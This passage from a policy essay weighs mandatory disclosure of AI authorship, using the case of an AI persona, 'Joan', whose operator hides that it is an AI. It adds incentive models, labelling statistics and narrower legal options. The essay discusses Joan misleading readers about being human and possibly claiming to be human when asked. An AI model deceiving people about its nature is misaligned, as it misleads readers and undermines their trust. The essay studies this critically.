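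Sometimes the merit of a work depends partly on who made it. Matplotlib had reserved its task for beginners so that a person would learn from it, which an agent's code could not achieve however fast it ran. WisBlawg's *If It’s Good Writing, So What if They Used AI?* (2026) summarises an essay by the writer Abi Awomosu, who thinks it matters much less whether an author used AI than whether the author's perspective and critical thinking shaped the work. This is a good defence of a columnist who uses AI, but it gives little support for hiding that Joan is an AI, because Joan's readers assume that a person's thinking shaped the posts.

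In a post about the California bill, EFF (2018) argued that mistaking a bot for a human isn't by itself a harm that justifies a legal duty. It said the harm comes from what the operator does with the mistake, such as faking public support before an election. This is persuasive for a bot that posts poems. But the persona misled the resident who asked whether Joan was in the room for the vote, even though no one faked public support.

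### Honest operators pay

A duty to disclose also penalises operators who obey it if others can safely ignore it. Let b be what an operator gains by hiding that the author is an AI, F the penalty for hiding it, and p the probability of having to pay. An operator who cares only about money discloses if

pF > b

Suppose Martin Reeve thinks that Joan's human persona is worth €2,000 a year to him in extra readers and influence, and that he has a 5% chance of being fined. Disclosure would be in his financial interest only if the fine exceeded €40,000. If his firm has a turnover of €200,000, the EU's limit for small businesses caps the fine at €6,000, so his expected penalty is €300. With a €6,000 fine, he would disclose that Joan is an AI only if he thought his chance of being fined was more than one in three. A rival blogger who labels her agent out of principle would lose readers to him.

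Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, develop this reasoning in a mathematical model of a platform and its creators. In their model, concealment pays only if the platform fails to detect it, and readers punish exposed creators more than honest ones. Let V be the value of an AI-written blog that readers don't know is AI-written. A label leaves a fraction f of that value, and being caught reduces what remains by a further factor k. The operator then compares two amounts:

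- Disclosing is worth fV.
- Hiding is worth (1 − p)V + p(fkV − F).

If V = 100, f = 0.8, k = 0.8 and p = 0.1, disclosing is worth 80 and hiding is worth 90 + 0.1 × (64 − F), or 96.4 − 0.1F. Disclosure is the better choice only if the penalty F exceeds 164, which is more than the whole blog is worth.

The model also predicts that when AI content is good but not overwhelmingly so, creators whose audiences strongly dislike AI will avoid it, those with moderately averse audiences will use it secretly, and those whose audiences hardly mind will disclose it. Labels therefore appear mainly to the readers who care least about them. Wu and colleagues also find that mandatory disclosure reduces creators' total earnings, even when it raises the platform's profit. Once AI content becomes valuable enough, the platform does best with no penalty for nondisclosure, because exposing popular AI content reduces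 its revenue.

These results come from a model, not measurements. The model leaves out readers' interest in knowing who wrote something, and it assumes that wrongly accused humans can clear themselves without effort or loss. But it gives a reason to doubt that platforms will enforce disclosure strictly if left to themselves.

Evidence from publishing fits the prediction that few people volunteer that they used AI. The newspaper researchers checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5% of authors and 94% of publishers hadn't disclosed any AI use. Dibia cites a study of 14,419 self-published novels in which none of the books with a lot of AI text disclosed it, and these books took top sales ranks from books without AI text. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren’t Disclosing AI Use* (2026), the owner of a company that edits academic papers reports a surge in requests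 to remove traces of AI. Some authors also know that publishers rarely check. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) points out that disclosure brings stigma before readers have had time to judge the work.

Regulators can raise the fine, F, but a fine large enough to deter Reeve at 5% odds would be harsh for a local blogger who forgot a label. Raising p, the chance of being caught, is fairer, and platforms can do so by requiring every bot that uses their official tools to register. A third option is to reduce b, the benefit of hiding. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* proposes that academic journals promise not to penalise authors for honest disclosure and tell reviewers how to interpret it. A social network could likewise promise not to show labelled posts to fewer people. Readers could still stop reading those posts, so some advantage in hiding would remain.

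### What an unlabelled post tells readers

First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* warned that labels could mislead people about the content that doesn't carry them. How badly depends on how many AI posts go unlabelled. Suppose AI agents write half of the posts on a site, and no human post carries an AI label by mistake. Out of 100 posts:

| | No labels | 40% of AI posts labelled | 80% of AI posts labelled |
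|---|---|---|---|
| AI posts with a label | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| AI posts without a label | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Human posts | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that an unlabelled post is by AI | 50/100 = 1/2 | 30/80 = 3/8 | 10/60 = 1/6 |

More generally, if a is the share of posts that AI writes and c is the share of AI posts that carry labels, the chance that an unlabelled post is by AI is a(1 − c)/(1 − ac).

In both cases with labelling, an unlabelled post is more likely to have been written by a human than it would be if there were no labels. A reader who becomes less suspicious of unlabelled posts by the right amount is therefore better off. A reader who takes a missing label as proof of a human author will be wrong about one unlabelled post in six, or three in eight if labelling is poor. Experiments on implied authenticity suggest that people do become less suspicious, but only slightly. The AI posts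 that remain unlabelled are also unlikely to be typical, since they include those whose operators gain most from hiding that they use AI.

Actual labelling rates are closer to 40% than to 80%. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the AI-generated content that the researchers uploaded with standard machine-readable marks. In a sample of public posts on sensitive subjects, the platforms labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

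The evidence most relevant to agents comes from TikTok. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) followed 354 accounts that use automated tools to publish AI content in bulk. In one month, the accounts published more than 43,000 posts and drew 4.5 billion views. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, creators had labelled about 30% of these accounts' posts and disclosed AI in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%.

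For text, the newspaper figures are worse. If 9% of articles contain AI writing and about 5% of those disclose it, an article without a notice still has about an 8.6% chance of containing AI writing, so a reader would learn almost nothing from the missing notice. Most of those papers had no legal duty to disclose in 2025, so the disclosure rate under the EU's new rules could be much higher.

### Blurred authorship and too many labels

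Labels are less informative when nearly everyone writes with some help from AI. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues once supported mandatory disclosure in academic papers, but in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (2025) they argue against requiring it when AI only helps with writing. They compare such AI to a word processor, which researchers depend on but never acknowledge. Few authors could say which sentences an AI had written or edited, and a general note that "ChatGPT was used" wouldn't show readers which claims to check. Mandatory disclosure also can't be reliably enforced, and it might expose authors to reviewers' prejudice by revealing that they aren't native English speakers.

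But Hosseini and colleagues distinguish polishing a text from generating one. They think the distinction holds even though there is no sharp line between the two, because an AI generally does what its user asks, so someone who asks only for better grammar won't usually get new paragraphs. Their argument supports exempting the columnist who uses AI to tidy her grammar, but not Joan, whose operator asks for whole articles and doesn't read them.

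Google raised the related problem of label fatigue when it signed the EU's Code of Practice in July 2026. Massin, who heads the company's relations with the EU institutions, wrote that if "overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures" flooded online content, people would find it harder to get clear context. She added that more regulation while the technology was still developing could undermine Europe's aims of competitiveness and simpler rules. Darren McKee suggests in *Should AI systems have to identify themselves?* that people might treat AI notices like cookie notices and just click "accept".

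Google offered no evidence that this was happening, and it has an interest in lighter rules. PPC Land (2026) notes that Google both sells generative AI tools and runs platforms that distribute what they produce, and that it leaves advertisers responsible for disclosure in its advertising products. The concern is still reasonable, because a label tells readers less when the duty covers more kinds of AI use. Suppose that of 100 posts, people write 30 without AI and 60 with some help from it, and unsupervised agents write the other 10. If every use of AI requires a label, 70 posts will carry one, and only 10 of those will come from unsupervised agents. If the duty covers only unsupervised agents, just those 10 posts will carry a label, and readers will know that an unsupervised agent wrote each one.

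### False accusation

People already accuse human authors of being AI, and a duty to disclose would make the accusation more serious. Telling a blogger that she sounds like ChatGPT is an insult, and where the law requires a label on AI writing, the remark also implies that she is breaking the law.

Platforms look for bots by examining internet addresses, mouse movements and typing rhythm. EFF said the people most likely to suffer include those who hide their address for privacy and disabled people who dictate their posts instead of typing, since both can look suspicious. EFF added that a "centaur", a human and a machine working as a team, is hard to classify. Ordinary users can't see the signals platforms use, so their reports give a platform little help in deciding who is human. The Knight essay therefore accepts that platforms may take such reports but opposes laws that force platforms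 to act on them.

Watermarks might make the unfairness worse. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* raises the concern that people will treat a watermark as a sign of wrongdoing even when the author had a good reason to use AI. Users who know how to avoid watermarks would escape suspicion more easily. A resident who translated her own column with Claude could face more questions than an operator who runs a model at home that doesn't watermark its text.

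Labels could also protect human authors. In the calculation above, labelling 80% of AI posts cuts the chance that an unlabelled author is an AI from one in two to one in six, so readers would have less reason to suspect human authors. Those authors would benefit only if readers reasoned that way and most operators complied. Rules about evidence would help them even if neither condition held. An authority could require more than a detector's score before it investigated, and leave the burden of proof with the accuser.

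### Narrower duties

Legislators could try to avoid this damage by asking for less. The table compares five narrower duties, each considered alone.

| Objection | Label on the account only | Truthful answer when asked | Duty only above a certain reach | Duty only on public matters | Operator known only to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Operator stays unnamed | Operator stays unnamed | Small critics are exempt | Dissidents and whistleblowers bear most of the burden | Hidden from readers, but not from courts or hackers |
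| Merit | Readers may still dismiss the posts | Only those who learn the answer may dismiss them | Small blogs get a fair hearing | Political posts suffer most | No label to prejudice readers |
| Honest operators pay | Yes | Less, if few people ask | Only large ones | Only those who cover public affairs | Very little |
| False reassurance | Remains | No missing label to misread | Affects readers who don't know the threshold | Affects readers who don't know the limits | None from labels |
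| Blurred authorship and fatigue | Much reduced | Almost none | Fewer labels | Fewer labels, but disputes over subject | None |
| False accusation | Remains | Remains | Fewer possible targets | Political critics are the likeliest targets | Depends on who must register |

A label on the account would spare the columnist and most other people who write with AI. This rule would need a careful definition of a bot. EFF praised SB 1001 for covering only accounts that are almost fully automated. The Knight essay contrasts SB 1001 with a 2019 US Senate bill that covered any software that imitated human activity online. Read literally, the Senate bill would include scheduled posts and the dictation software that some disabled people rely on. An account label does little for readers of a blog on the operator's own website unless the law also requires a notice there.

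Reeve would lose less under a duty to answer truthfully when asked, so he would be more likely to comply. He would keep the readers who never wonder whether Joan is an AI, which makes b smaller and the condition pF > b easier to meet. An inspector could test compliance by asking Joan, but if Joan claimed to be human, the inspector would still need proof that it was an AI. A human critic could answer truthfully without giving her name, though a suspicious councillor might not believe her. The main weakness is that the readers whom the persona has deceived most completely don't suspect anything, so they don't ask. An agent that never replies to anyone would also escape the duty.

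A duty that applied only above a certain audience size would exempt hobbyists and many local whistleblowers. It would still cover the TikTok accounts, which averaged about 105,000 views per post, but it could miss a case like Aldermere, because a blog with a few hundred readers can influence a planning committee if several of those readers are councillors. Operators could also divide their audience. If the threshold were 10,000 followers, 20 agents with 900 followers each could reach up to 18,000 people without a label. To prevent this, a regulator would have to count followers per operator, which requires knowing which accounts each operator runs.

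Limiting the duty to public matters, as the EU does for text, would cover posts that can affect a vote or a policy and exempt surreal stories and birthday poems. But it would also cover the clerk's story about the council contract and most writing by dissidents, so it wouldn't protect the people the anonymity objection is about. The limit would also invite a free-speech challenge in the United States.

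EFF has said that targeted labels might be justified for bots that try to win votes, especially when an operator uses them to reach far more people than human-run accounts could. A duty limited by subject and scale in this way would cover a large campaign but not Joan or the clerk. Legislators may find it too narrow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in 2025 that SB 1001 was written when people mainly feared bots that influenced sales and elections, and that generative AI had since raised the same concern in many other settings.

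A narrower duty could require operators to identify themselves only to the platform. A councillor whom Joan defamed could then ask a court for Reeve's name, and no AI label would prejudice readers against accurate posts. This duty avoids most of the objections to AI disclosure because it doesn't require it. But readers would still think Joan was a person, and they would have no help in deciding what to trust.

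The clerk would be safe from her colleagues, but less safe from a government that can demand the platform's records or a hacker who steals them. EFF raised a similar concern in 2026, that a Californian age-verification law would lead to more identity checks, body scans and leaks. Legislators would also have to decide who registers. If everyone must register, the platform holds the name of every anonymous critic. If only operators of AI agents must, human authors could again have to prove they are human. Storing a working contact address instead of a legal name would reduce the damage from a leak. Reeve would still receive the misquoted councillor's complaint, but a court would find it harder to identify him if he ignored it.
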